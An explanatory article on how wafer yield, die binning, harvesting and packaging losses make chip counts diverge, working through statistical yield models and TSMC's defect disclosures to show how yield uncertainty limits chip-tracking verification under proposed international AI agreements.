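# Wafer yield, binning and salvaged dies as causes of mismatch in AI chip counts

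## From wafer starts to finished accelerators

An AI accelerator is a packaged computer chip built for training and running AI models. A factory called a fab makes its circuits on silicon wafers, thin discs usually 300 millimetres across. Nvidia, which designs most accelerators, owns no fab and buys wafers from a contract manufacturer, or foundry, chiefly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). There is no fixed ratio between the foundry's count of wafers and Nvidia's count of accelerators, because some wafers break, some circuits are faulty, some faulty circuits go into cheaper products, and assembly ruins some of the good ones.

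Grunewald and Phenicie, in *How AI Chips Are Made*, define yield as the percentage of chips without defects. They point out that a higher yield directly increases profit, which helps explain why manufacturers guard their yield figures. Several proposals for international agreements on AI would have inspectors track chips from the fab onward, and those inspectors would need yield figures to estimate how many accelerators a given number of wafers should produce.

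### One batch through the line

A wafer start is a blank wafer entering the production line, whether or not it is finished. Over hundreds of steps, the fab repeatedly deposits thin layers of material, exposes a light-sensitive coating through a patterned mask, and etches away the material the pattern leaves uncovered. This forms the transistors first, then the metal wiring between them. At this stage, the fab loses whole wafers. A wafer may break, a machine fault may ruin it, or engineers may remove it for experiments. Line yield is the share of started wafers that leave the fab intact.

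A finished wafer carries a grid of identical rectangular circuits, which a machine cuts apart into dies. A die site is a position where a complete die fits, whether or not the die works. Rectangles do not tile a circle, so some space at the wafer's edge is always wasted, but anyone who knows the die's dimensions can calculate the loss. A wafer has sixty-odd sites for dies of about 800 square millimetres, roughly the size of the largest accelerator dies.

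The next step is wafer test, in which a machine lowers fine probes onto each die, runs electrical checks and stores a map of the results. Manufacturers commonly probe the dies while the wafer is still whole and may test them again after cutting, although Grunewald and Phenicie, in a simplified account, place die testing after the cutting. Die yield is the share of die sites on finished wafers that pass the test for a given product. One wafer can have several correct die yields at once, because a die can fail the test for the flagship and pass the test for a cheaper product.

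Manufacturers create these lesser products through binning and harvesting. Binning means sorting working dies by measured speed, power consumption or number of working units, so dies from neighbouring sites on a wafer may be sold under different names. Harvesting makes use of partly defective dies. An accelerator die contains many copies of the same computing unit, so the designer can switch off a faulty copy and sell the rest as a working chip. An inspector who counts only flagship chips cannot tell whether the other dies were sold in cheaper products or thrown away.

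A saw or laser then separates the dies, cracking a few of them. Dies that have passed enough tests for the manufacturer to trust them in a package are called known-good dies. The standard is strict because one bad part can ruin the whole package. An accelerator's package holds one or more compute dies beside stacks of memory dies called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and TSMC joins them on a shared silicon layer in a process it calls CoWoS. Packaging yield is the share of assembled packages that work. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists usable yield, along with bandwidth and power use, among the things that packaging determines when a system contains several expensive dies. Packaging affects usable yield because the good dies and memory in a failed package are lost too.

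Memory counts are also hard to convert into accelerator counts. Grunewald and Phenicie describe Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, as a compute die with six memory stacks around it, but two of the three versions they list ship with only five stacks enabled.

The last step is final test, which includes "burn-in", a period of operation at extreme temperatures and voltages. Some packages fail, and others work but run too slowly or too hot for the intended product, so there is a second round of binning. The share that passes is the final-test yield, and each package that passes is a finished accelerator. Grunewald and Phenicie, however, use "accelerator" for the larger device that contains the packaged chip, so two people could disagree about a count only because they define the word differently.

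### The yield chain

Put together, the steps give a chain of multiplications:

finished accelerators = wafer starts × line yield × die sites per wafer × die yield × packaging yield × final-test yield ÷ compute dies per accelerator

The calculation in the middle of the chain is standard in chip design. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) calculates the number of functional dies on a wafer by multiplying the dies per wafer by the yield and rounding down. The table below uses invented percentages to illustrate the full chain for 10,000 wafers, with two compute dies per accelerator.

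| Stage | Assumed value | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts | | 10,000 wafers |
| Wafers that leave the fab intact | line yield 95% | 9,500 wafers |
| Die sites on those wafers | 60 per wafer | 570,000 sites |
| Dies that pass wafer test | die yield 70% | 399,000 dies |
| Packages assembled | 2 compute dies each | 199,500 packages |
| Packages that work | packaging yield 95% | about 189,500 packages |
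| Packages that pass final test | final-test yield 98% | about 185,700 accelerators |

Without losses, the same wafers would have made 300,000 accelerators. In this example, 38 percent of that potential output is lost without any theft.

The formula simplifies production. It has no term for dies that crack during cutting, so analysts must count them under either die yield or packaging yield, and both sides of a comparison must make the same choice. A product line that uses harvested dies needs its own branch of the chain, drawing on the same die sites. The formula also omits memory, though a shortage of HBM or of CoWoS capacity can leave good dies in storage, neither lost nor finished. Wafers take months to pass through the line, so the accelerators that a designer ships this quarter come from wafers that the foundry started in an earlier one. If production is growing fast, comparing wafer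 starts with accelerator shipments for the same quarter will show a shortfall even when both counts are accurate.

### Who would count chips, and where

Proposals to verify limits on AI development rely heavily on hardware, because the largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips and few factories can make them. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), so a verification system would need the cooperation of relatively few companies. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. Inspectors could check later sales and installations against a count that began at the factory.

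Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a directory listing the owner of every specialised AI chip. To fill it, an international consortium would monitor the production lines at advanced fabs, of which Shavit counted fewer than two dozen worldwide. A chain of custody would cover the wafers and later the dies cut from them, and the most recent holder would be responsible for any that went missing. Shavit thought that counting all cutting-edge chips this way might be "relatively straightforward". That seems right for wafers, but the number of good dies on each wafer is unknown when it leaves the production line, so the rule about missing dies can be enforced only if someone also records the dies that were scrapped.

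Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, listed similar measures in more detail. Key production sites would register with a central verifier, firms would document each transfer and storage of components, and inspectors with cameras would check that a fab had the capacity it declared and was making nothing unauthorised. The fab inspections would include inventory audits, which depend on yield because an auditor has to decide whether the number of good dies is consistent with the number of wafers used. Scher and Thiergart rated such inspections as highly feasible within a year, assuming very strong political will, and left the details of tracking chip production to future work.

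Article VI of *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the companion website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes the broadest monitoring. A new international agency would monitor the fabrication of HBM and logic chips, then testing, packaging and assembly, and would track every new AI chip until it was installed in a declared facility. Production would stop where tracking proved infeasible. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that does not yet exist.

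*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a close variant of the draft and contains two provisions that bear directly on yield. One would let the treaty's governing council cap the total annual production of AI chips. The other would count broken and defective AI chips as functional until the treaty's technical body certified their destruction, and would bar anyone from salvaging their components without permission. The agreement also leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex. If that definition included bare dies, the technical body would have to certify the destruction of all 171,000 dies that failed wafer test in the example above, and the status of harvested dies would need a ruling.

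In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals of this kind. Six include some form of production tracking, three include fab inspections and two include production caps. Koopmanschap and Barten also describe a regime that tracks every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation, and judge it technically sufficient to keep new chips under control.

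None of these production-tracking provisions includes a figure for yield losses or a rule for setting one. This matters because the permitted quantities are small. The draft treaty requires monitoring for any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Grunewald and Phenicie cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, and one percent of that is 15,000 to 20,000 chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the training limit in their agreement, 10^24 arithmetic operations. At the same efficiency, 15,000 would need less than a day.

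Koopmanschap and Barten argue that chip tracking works in principle at any threshold, however low, because inspectors follow each chip individually. This holds only once each chip has an identity to follow. Before wafer test, an inspector can count only positions on a wafer, without knowing what share of them will yield chips worth tracking. The resulting uncertainty in the chip count grows with total production, and lowering the threshold does not reduce it.

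A stolen die still needs HBM, and a packaging line able to join the two, before it can work as an accelerator. Shavit warned in 2023 that the facilities for cutting and packaging wafers were less concentrated than fabs. That is true of chip packaging in general, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC dominates the CoWoS packaging used in frontier accelerators, with no alternative at comparable scale or yield, and that only three firms make HBM. Monitoring memory and packaging along with the fab, as Article VI would, therefore gives inspectors two more chances to catch diverted dies. This makes the wafer-to-die count less critical, but it is still necessary because a state that planned to leave an agreement could store dies and build the packaging line later.

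Checks that avoid yield figures are less precise. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could estimate a fab's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines, the tools that print the circuit patterns. A fab running well below that maximum could still make many undeclared chips without exceeding it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, proposes meters on the chip-making machines, checks on the fab's purchases of materials, and continuous monitoring of everything that leaves through the gates. Meters and purchase records show how many wafers the fab processed, but inspectors still need the yield to convert wafers into chips. Gate monitoring can catch an undeclared shipment whatever the yield. A production cap like the one in *Technical Requirements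 for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also raises the question of whether it applies to wafers, dies or accelerators. If it applies to accelerators and inspectors can see only wafers, they can enforce it only as precisely as they know the yield.

### A loss and uncertainty about a loss

Reconciliation means comparing the count at one production stage with the count at the next, after allowing for expected losses. The tolerance is the largest unexplained difference that the inspector accepts before raising an alarm. An industry that throws away a third of its output does not need an enormous tolerance if the inspector can predict that loss accurately.

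Suppose an inspector knows from reliable test records that die yield in the example was exactly 70 percent. The inspector can subtract the failed dies and the other known losses, and expect about 185,700 accelerators. If the inspector knows only that die yield was between 65 and 75 percent, the expected output ranges from about 172,500 to 199,000, a spread of about 26,500 accelerators. Any count in that range is consistent with honest bookkeeping.

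Chip counts can be easier to verify when yield is low than when it is high, if the inspector knows the low yield more precisely. If die yield in the example falls to 40 percent, with everything else fixed, but the inspector knows it to within one percentage point either way, the spread shrinks to about 5,300 accelerators. If yield is 90 percent but the inspector knows it only to within five points, the spread is again 26,500.

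Some of the uncertainty comes from chance. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* treats the number of working chips as random because defects occur at random during fabrication. Much of this randomness averages out over a large batch. If each of the 570,000 dies independently had a 70 percent chance of passing, the number of good dies would typically differ from 399,000 by about 350, or less than 0.1 percent. Real defects cluster, so the actual variation is larger, and statistical yield formulas describe it.

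The remaining uncertainty is mostly one-sided, because the manufacturer has a map of every wafer it tested and the inspector may not. A dishonest manufacturer could exploit this. If the true die yield was 70 percent and the manufacturer reported 65 percent, it could set aside 28,500 good dies and claim they were scrap. After ordinary packaging and test losses, those dies would make about 13,300 accelerators.

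The allowances also add up along the chain. Baker notes that the number of chips inspectors are prepared to miss in each part of a verification problem therefore has to be smaller than the number they are prepared to miss overall. An inspector who accepted a 2 percent shortfall at each of four successive stages could lose track of nearly 8 percent of the output without flagging a discrepancy.

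## What statistical theory predicts about yield

A large die is more likely than a small one to contain a defect, so die yield falls as dies get bigger. Engineers have refined formulas for this since the 1960s. The main inputs are die area (A) and defect density (D0), the average number of circuit-killing defects per square centimetre of wafer. An inspector can measure die area on a finished accelerator. Defect density is usually secret, though manufacturers have disclosed a few figures.

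The yields calculated below are for a die of 814 mm², the size of the compute die in Nvidia's H100, made on a process with 0.1 defects per cm². Both numbers appear in *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025), an article by Cerebras, which makes wafer-sized AI chips. The article gives the defect density as a reported value for TSMC's 5-nanometre process. The calculations assume that a single defect ruins the die. Harvesting makes the share of sellable dies higher than these yields.

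### Defects that land independently

Imagine dividing the die into n tiny patches, each with the same small chance, A·D0/n, of containing a defect. If defects land independently of one another, the chance that every patch is clean is (1 − A·D0/n)^n. As the patches shrink, that expression approaches

Y = e^(−A·D0)

This is the Poisson model, named after the probability distribution for counts of rare, independent events. The example die covers 8.14 cm², so it has 0.814 defects on average, and its yield is e^(−0.814), or 44.3 percent. Of every 100 such dies, about 44 have no defects, 36 have one, 15 have two and 5 have three or more. The 100 dies contain 81 defects but only 56 fail, because some defects land on dies that are already ruined.

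Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list the assumptions: defects are points, every defect causes a fault, and there is no correlation between their positions.

The yield of a large die is very sensitive to D0, because the formula multiplies D0 by the area before taking the exponential. Raising D0 from 0.09 to 0.12 defects per cm² lowers the yield of the example die from 48.1 to 37.7 percent, but lowers that of a 1 cm² die only from 91.4 to 88.7 percent. So an estimate of D0 that is accurate enough for a phone chip may be too rough for an accelerator.

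Defect densities from different production steps add up in this model. Leachman (2014), in *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, a set of university course notes, uses this to calculate how much an improvement at one step raises yield. If engineers remove 0.01 defects per cm² by fixing one step, the yield of the example die rises from 44.3 to 48.1 percent, and an outsider would have no way of seeing the change.

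### Why clustering raises yield

The Poisson model tends to predict too low a yield for large dies. According to Leachman, it is accurate for dies of up to about 0.25 cm² with less than one expected defect each. The example die meets the defect condition but has more than thirty times that area. *Yield Prediction for Integrated Circuits Manufacturing Through Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling* compared several statistical models on wafer maps from an industrial partner, and the Poisson version consistently underestimated the true yield.

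The reason is that defects cluster. A scratch or a splash of light-sensitive coating can leave many faults close together, and several faults on one die do no more harm than one. Suppose half of the wafer has no defects and the other half has 0.2 per cm², so that the average is still 0.1. All the dies in the clean half work, and 19.6 percent of those in the other half do. The overall yield is 59.8 percent, compared with 44.3 percent if the same number of defects were spread evenly. Any uneven spread raises yield in this way, because the curve e^(−x) bends upward, so clean regions gain more good dies than dirty regions lose.

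B. T. Murphy of Bell Labs dealt with this in 1964 by letting the defect density itself vary. If f(D) is the probability distribution of the density, with average D0, then

Y = ∫ e^(−A·D) f(D) dD

Each standard model assumes a different f. Nobody knew the true distribution, and early modelers chose f partly for mathematical convenience.

| Model | Assumed defect density | Formula | Yield of the example die |
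|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | The same everywhere | e^(−A·D0) | 44.3% |
| Murphy | A symmetrical triangular distribution from 0 to 2·D0, with its peak at D0 | ((1 − e^(−A·D0)) / (A·D0))² | 46.8% |
| Negative binomial | A gamma distribution, with cluster parameter α (here 2) | (1 + A·D0/α)^(−α) | 50.5% |
| Seeds | An exponential distribution, with many clean regions and a few very dirty ones | 1 / (1 + A·D0) | 55.1% |

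Given the same die and defect density, four textbook formulas predict yields that differ by almost eleven percentage points. For a 1 cm² die, they would all predict between 90 and 91 percent. The more complicated formulas are worth using for an accelerator die, but the choice hardly matters for small chips, which may be why NPTEL's *Module 11*, an Indian course on chip manufacturing, says that the complicated ones are usually not worth the trouble.

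The negative binomial model is the most flexible of the four. Its cluster parameter α describes how uneven the defect density is. The standard deviation of the density is D0 divided by the square root of α, so a small α means heavy clustering. At α = 1 the formula is the Seeds model, at about 5 it is close to Murphy's, and as α grows it approaches Poisson. The US industry's 1997 technology roadmap adopted the negative binomial model, according to Semiconductor Digest, and it is still common. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) uses it instead of Poisson because it captures clustering.

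This flexibility adds a second unknown, the cluster parameter α. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* gives typical values of roughly 0.3 to 7. The example die would have a yield of 67 percent at α = 0.3 and 46 percent at α = 7. NPTEL suggests using the Poisson and Seeds results as bounds on the yield, but the yield exceeds the upper bound, Seeds, if α is below 1. The typical values also may not apply to a particular factory. *Negative binomial yield model parameter extraction using wafer probe bin map data* (1998) reports that many of the wafers it analysed had higher cluster parameters than the literature usually gives. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* handles the problem by giving ranges for both the defect density and α for each manufacturing process.

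Bogdanov and colleagues explain that the usual negative binomial formula assumes defect clusters larger than the die, with defects spread evenly inside each cluster. Dies of about a square inch may be larger than the clusters, so they describe a different version for them. The example die is 1.26 square inches. If it straddled two independent regions, each covering half of it and each with α = 2, its yield would be 47.7 percent instead of 50.5 percent. This is closer to the Poisson estimate, so using a cluster parameter measured on small chips could lead to an overestimate of an accelerator's yield.

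### What a defect density means

A published D0 is hard to use without knowing which yield model produced it, because fabs do not usually count every fatal defect. They can instead measure yield and use a model to calculate D0. If 50.5 percent of a fab's 814 mm² dies work, the same wafers give a D0 of 0.084 per cm² under the Poisson model, 0.100 under the negative binomial model with α = 2, and 0.120 under the Seeds model.

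The mistake can be much worse with the Bose-Einstein model, which applies the Seeds formula separately to each of the n layers of the chip most prone to defects:

Y = 1 / (1 + A·D0)^n

Here D0 is the defect density per layer, so, as *Yield Models* notes, it differs from the D0 in the Poisson model. With ten such layers and 0.01 defects per cm² in each, the example die yields 45.7 percent. Entering the total density of 0.1 by mistake would give 0.3 percent.

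The maps that manufacturers make at wafer test avoid much of this trouble. Leachman describes one method, which treats neighbouring dies as one larger die that works only if all of its parts do. Clustering raises the share of pairs that work, because good dies tend to have good neighbours. In the negative binomial example with α = 2, 50.5 percent of single dies work. If dies were independent, 25.5 percent of pairs would work, compared with 30.4 percent if both dies lie in the same cluster. The 1998 study extracted its cluster parameters in this way, from groups of one, two and three dies.

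Maps also reveal losses that no formula based on scattered defects can describe. It is hard to control the thickness of deposited films near the edge of a wafer, for instance, and whole rings of dies may fail there. A badly adjusted machine may ruin the same part of every wafer it processes. Engineers call these losses systematic, and the simplest way to include them is to multiply:

Y = YS × e^(−A·D0)

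where YS is the yield that the fab would have if systematic losses were the only ones. If they cost 10 percent of the dies, the Poisson yield in the example falls from 44.3 to 39.9 percent.

Leachman works through an example using a stacked map, which shows the average yield at each position over 755 wafers. The best position yielded 57 percent, and he assumes that systematic problems did not affect it. Since the best of 372 positions must also have been slightly lucky, he lowers this figure to 51.8 percent as his estimate of the yield with random defects alone. Dividing the actual average yield of 43.1 percent by this estimate gives a YS of about 83 percent.

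In 2002 and 2003, Leachman and C. Neil Berglund surveyed fabs at five companies and applied this method to eleven products. Systematic losses were larger than random losses in eight of them. The fabs used processes several generations older than those that make AI chips, so the proportions may have changed. Still, Leachman notes that edge losses are worse for large dies, and accelerator dies are among the largest made. An estimate based only on D0 and A omits edge losses unless whoever calculated D0 already included them.

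### Counting die sites

An inspector also needs the number of die sites on a wafer. AnySilicon, a chip-industry website, bases its calculator on the usual approximation, in which d is the diameter of the wafer and S is the area of the die:

sites ≈ π·d²/(4·S) − π·d/√(2·S)

The first term is the area of the wafer divided by the area of the die, which is 86.8 for an 814 mm² die on a 300 mm wafer. The second term estimates how many dies are lost at the edge. It is the circumference of the wafer divided by the diagonal of a square die, which is 23.4 here. The difference, rounded down, is 63 dies.

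Cerebras, however, counts 72 complete dies of this size on a wafer. The approximation is a smooth formula, but the real count changes in jumps, and small changes in layout can add or remove several dies at once. *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas* (de Vries, 2005) compared such formulas with exact counts and found coefficients that make them accurate enough for dies of different areas and shapes. TechInsights, a chip analysis firm, offers a calculator that takes the width and height of the die, the width of the lanes between dies, the unusable margin at the wafer's edge and the number of sites used for test structures.

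The number of complete dies that fit on a wafer depends on the layout. If the die is a square about 28.5 mm on each side and one sits at the exact centre of the wafer, 69 fit when there are no saw lanes and no unusable margin. With lanes 0.1 mm wide and a 3 mm margin, the same arrangement holds only 61. Shifting the whole grid by half a die in both directions raises that to 68. A layout with no lanes or margin can reach 72 if each row is shifted sideways independently, but a saw making straight cuts across the wafer could not separate those dies. Seventy-two is therefore probably a ceiling rather than a production figure.

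Over 10,000 wafers, the gap between 63 and 72 sites per wafer is 90,000 die sites, which is larger than most discrepancies an inspector would be looking for. The inspector can resolve it by counting the sites on one wafer or checking the layout file, since every wafer of a given product normally carries the same pattern. That count stays valid until the manufacturer changes the layout. AnySilicon recommends getting the final number from the foundry.

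### Chance and ignorance

Even when the inspector knows the true yield, chance moves the number of good dies slightly. Ten thousand finished wafers with 63 sites each have 630,000 die sites. If each die works with probability 44.3 percent, independently of the others, the expected number of good dies is about 279,000. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from that average, is

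√(630,000 × 0.443 × 0.557) ≈ 400 dies

The count would fall within about 800 of the expected number 95 percent of the time.

If the inspector's yield estimate is wrong by five percentage points, the predicted count will be off by 5 percent of 630,000, or 31,500 dies, which is about eighty times the standard deviation. Five points is a modest error for someone working from theory. If the inspector knows D0 exactly but not how defects cluster, the choice between the Poisson and Seeds models changes the predicted count by about 68,000 dies. If the inspector accepts the Poisson model but knows only that D0 is between 0.09 and 0.12, the predicted count can vary by about 66,000 dies.

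The figure of 400 is too low for real factories, because dies made together tend to fail together. An article from ASM International, a materials-engineering society, explains that some manufacturing steps act on part of a wafer, others on the whole wafer and others on a batch. Wafers move through the fab in batches called lots, often of 25. *Sequential Screening in Semiconductor Manufacturing, I* (Ou and Wein, 1992) describes how wafers in the same lot come to share faults. They may go through a furnace together, or a machine may process them one at a time with the same setup. A flaw in the mask can spoil the same position on wafer after wafer.

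Ou and Wein also measured the effect in 53 lots from one factory. For each lot, they divided the variance of the number of good dies per wafer by the mean. If dies failed independently, that ratio would be below 1. It averaged 7.6 and ranged from 1.8 to 30.3. The models they tried first treated dies as independent and led to a testing policy that threw away too many wafers.

If wafers varied independently, a ratio of 7.6 would raise the standard deviation for 10,000 wafers of the example die from 400 to about 1,500. This estimate is probably too high, because the wafers in the study would have held hundreds of smaller dies, so a shared fault could affect more dies per wafer. But the ratio covers only variation among wafers within a lot, and average yield also differed greatly between lots in the data.

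*Multilevel Clustering Fault Model for IC Manufacture*, by Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Rudnev, combines these effects in a single formula for the variance of the number of faults. The formula adds a term for each level of clustering: differences between regions of a wafer, between wafers in a lot and between lots. Faults are most strongly correlated between dies in the same region, less so between regions of the same wafer and less still between wafers in the same lot. The model assumes that separate lots are independent.

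The last assumption determines how fast the uncertainty shrinks. The 10,000 wafers make up 400 lots of 25, with 1,575 die sites in each lot. Suppose that average yield varies from lot to lot with a standard deviation of five percentage points, an invented but plausible figure. One lot would typically be about 79 good dies above or below average. Over 400 independent lots, high-yield and low-yield lots largely cancel out, and the total has a standard deviation of 79 × √400, or about 1,600 dies. Including the variation within lots raises this to about 2,100.

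| Finished wafers | Standard deviation, independent dies | Standard deviation, shared faults within wafers and lots | Effect of a five-point error in the assumed yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 120 dies (0.4%) | 680 dies (2.4%) | 3,150 dies (11%) |
| 10,000 | 400 dies (0.14%) | 2,100 dies (0.8%) | 31,500 dies (11%) |
| 100,000 | 1,200 dies (0.04%) | 6,800 dies (0.2%) | 315,000 dies (11%) |

The percentages are shares of the expected number of good dies. When production grows a hundredfold, chance variation in the count grows only tenfold, because it rises with the square root of the number of independent lots. An error in the assumed yield applies to every die in the same direction, so the resulting error in the count grows in proportion to production. Clustering makes chance variation several times larger, but at 10,000 wafers it is still small compared with the error from the assumed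 yield.

This depends on the lots being independent. Ou and Wein thought that links between consecutive lots were weak in practice, because lots that share a furnace at one step are soon processed separately. But a change of recipe, or a contaminated chemical used across the fab, could affect hundreds of lots at once. If all 400 lots lost five points of yield this way, the count would fall by 31,500 dies, the same shortfall as if the inspector had assumed a yield five points too high. An inspector with only the total could not tell whether the cause was a real drop in yield, a wrong assumption about yield, or theft.

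Yield also changes as engineers learn, so even an accurate figure goes out of date. In the survey by Leachman and Berglund, the share of dies lost on the most recent generation with enough data fell by an average of 6.5 percent a month. If the example die improved at that rate, its yield would rise from 44.3 to 47.9 percent in a month. An inspector who still used last month's figure would underestimate the output of 10,000 wafers by nearly 23,000 good dies.

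## What manufacturers have disclosed about defects, failed ramps and scrapped wafers

Some of the most detailed public measurements from inside fabs are more than twenty years old. In 2002–03, Leachman and Berglund surveyed five members of International Sematech, a research consortium of chipmakers. The companies supplied wafer maps, yield histories and accounts of how their engineers tracked down faults. Their processes ranged from 350 down to 130 nanometres, so the percentages are out of date, but TSMC's recent public figures don't break down yield losses by cause.

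### Losses inside five companies' fabs

Yields differed between fabs even on the same generation of process. At one company, 82 percent of the 180-nanometre dies worked, each with an area of 0.66 cm². Another company's 180-nanometre die was less than half that size, so the formulas would predict a higher yield, but only 36 percent worked. After setting aside systematic losses, Leachman put the random defect densities at 0.12 and 1.44 per cm², a factor of twelve. One product may have been much newer than the other.

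Some of the variation arises because a fab starts a new process with poor yields and raises them as engineers find and fix faults. Leachman recorded the number of months from the first wafer start at any of the companies until one of them had cut losses to a given level, adjusting the figures to a die of 0.5 cm².

| Process generation | Months until 50% lost | Until 40% lost | Until 30% lost | Until 20% lost |
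|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 nm | 16 | 17 | 27 | 55 |
| 250 nm | 22 | 24 | 45 | 61 |
| 180 nm | 24 | 31 | 36 | 36 |

On the 180-nanometre generation, the share of dies lost fell by 2.1 percent a month on the slowest-improving product and 12 percent a month on the fastest. If both had started at a 50 percent yield, the slowest would reach 56 percent after six months and the fastest 77 percent. An inspector can expect yield to rise on a new process, but the average fall in losses, 6.5 percent a month, is a poor guide to any one product.

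Systematic losses exceeded random ones in most of the products, and they often follow a visible pattern. In Leachman's example of 755 wafers, systematic losses lowered yield by 8.7 percentage points. Yields were weak around the edge of the wafer and at its exact centre, a pattern that randomly scattered particles would not produce.

Some systematic losses come in bursts. Leachman's histogram of wafer yields had a long tail of low-yield wafers, whereas chance alone would have produced something close to a symmetrical bell curve. The tail came from excursions, in which a process or machine drifts out of control and ruins an unusual number of dies.

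An inspector who examines only a few wafers can miss a long tail of low-yield ones and overestimate the average yield. Suppose that 95 of every 100 wafers yield 50 percent and the other five yield 10 percent. The true average is 48 percent, but a random sample of ten wafers has a 60 percent chance of including no bad ones, in which case the inspector would estimate 50 percent. Across 10,000 wafers with 63 die sites each, that estimate would overstate the number of good dies by 12,600.

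Reported die yield also depends on how a fab accounts for bad wafers. The companies in the survey reported the share of wafers that survived wafer test separately from the die yield on those wafers. In the example, a fab that throws away the five bad wafers can truthfully report a die yield of 50 percent, while a fab that keeps them reports 48 percent. An inspector who mixed up the two rules would count the same bad wafers twice or miss them.

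Leachman recommends that fabs keep a running account of every known cause of loss. In one example, engineers attribute the loss of 23 percent of dies to random defects, 7 percent to excursions, 6 percent to the wafer's edge and 8 percent to missing patterns and failures in an electrical test. They then compare the total, 44 percent, with the actual loss to see how much remains unexplained. An inspector would find such an account very useful, although it would show that manufacturers cannot always explain their losses.

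### TSMC's defect densities

TSMC calls its recent process generations N7, N5, N3 and N2, from oldest to newest. In 2019 it gave a defect density of 0.09 per cm² for N7, three quarters after high-volume production began, according to *'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'* (Cutress, 2020). In August 2020 TSMC showed that N5 had fewer defects than N7 at the same point in development. From a second chart, Cutress read a density of 0.10 to 0.11 for N5, which TSMC expected to fall below 0.10 in the next quarter. Cutress suggested that newer machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light might explain part of the improvement. One step on such a machine can replace four on an older one, which leaves fewer chances to introduce a defect.

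Cutress also notes that a density below 0.5 defects per cm² is usually good. That rule of thumb suits small chips. At a density of 0.5, the Poisson yield would be 61 percent for a 1 cm² die but 1.7 percent for the 814 mm² example die.

Even the N7 figure is coarse for such a large die. The published value of 0.09 could have been rounded from anything between 0.085 and 0.095, which corresponds to yields between 50.1 and 46.1 percent for the example die. Over 10,000 wafers, rounding alone makes the number of good dies uncertain by nearly 25,000.

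Later disclosures contain less information. In April 2025, two quarters before N2 was due to enter mass production, TSMC compared its defect density with that of N3, N5 and N7 on a chart running from three quarters before mass production to six quarters after. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* reports that N2 had fewer defects than all three predecessors at the same stage. It also describes N2's curve as starting above N5's and then closely following N3's. The article gives no densities that would show whether both descriptions are right, and its picture of the chart is credited to an AI image generator, so measuring the curves would be pointless.

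A relative comparison still gives a rough bound. N2 entered volume production in late 2025. If its defect density has stayed below N7's curve, it would have dropped below 0.09 by about the third quarter of 2026, and the example die would have a yield of at least 48 percent, counting only random defects. This assumes that TSMC dates the start of production and calculates defect density the same way for both processes, which an outsider cannot check.

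In 2026 TSMC mostly described its yields in words. *Dr. Cliff Hou and the TSMC N2 Process Technology* (Nenni, 2026) reports that Hou, a senior vice president, told customers that N2's yield had improved along a better curve despite the greater complexity of the process. Hou also described consistent improvements in yield and defect density on large, complex dies. TSMC's annual report for 2025 describes "excellent progress" on N2's yield, and a press release (TSMC, 2026) refers to the "strong yield performance" of its 2-nanometre processes. TSMC gave no numbers with these descriptions, but at a symposium in May it reported that CoWoS packaging had a yield above 98 percent, according to New Kerala's *TSMC Unveils 2nm Roadmap and Advanced Packaging Breakthroughs at Symposium* (2026).

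Hou said TSMC expected the number of wafers it shipped for AI accelerators to grow elevenfold between 2022 and 2026, and shipments of chips larger than 500 mm² to grow sixfold. Volume affects yield because a fab that processes more wafers finds its faults sooner. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC considers production volume and product variety the main reasons defect density falls. A yield estimate from the early, low-volume months of a process is therefore likely to be too low for later production.

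A single defect density for a whole process also doesn't show differences between products. TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025. Leachman found that devices made with the same basic technology varied remarkably in their sensitivity to faults, as did circuit blocks within one device. The densities for N7 and N5 were published without a die size, a customer's product or the yield model used to calculate them. Cutress expected the first N5 products to be smartphone processors, whose dies are far smaller than an accelerator's. TSMC also presents these figures to customers whose orders it wants, so it has a reason to choose flattering comparisons.

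### Percentages without a die size

In December 2024 a Taiwanese newspaper, the Liberty Times, reported that TSMC's trial production of N2 had exceeded a 60 percent yield. According to TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Trial Yield Reportedly Exceeds 60%* (2024), Pat Gelsinger, who had just left as Intel's chief executive, objected, writing that anyone who judges a process by a yield percentage without defining the die size does not understand semiconductor yield.

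Gelsinger had a stake in the argument, because rumours at the time put the yield of Intel's own new process below 10 percent. But the arithmetic supports the objection. If the trial die measured 1 cm², a 60 percent yield implies a Poisson defect density of 0.51 defects per cm², and the 814 mm² example die would yield less than 2 percent at that density. If the trial die measured 814 mm², the same yield implies a density of only 0.06 defects per cm².

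The objection applies to comparisons between processes. But an inspector reconciling the output of one product does need the yield percentage for that product in that fab and period. Defect density is useful mainly for estimating this percentage when the manufacturer will not disclose it.

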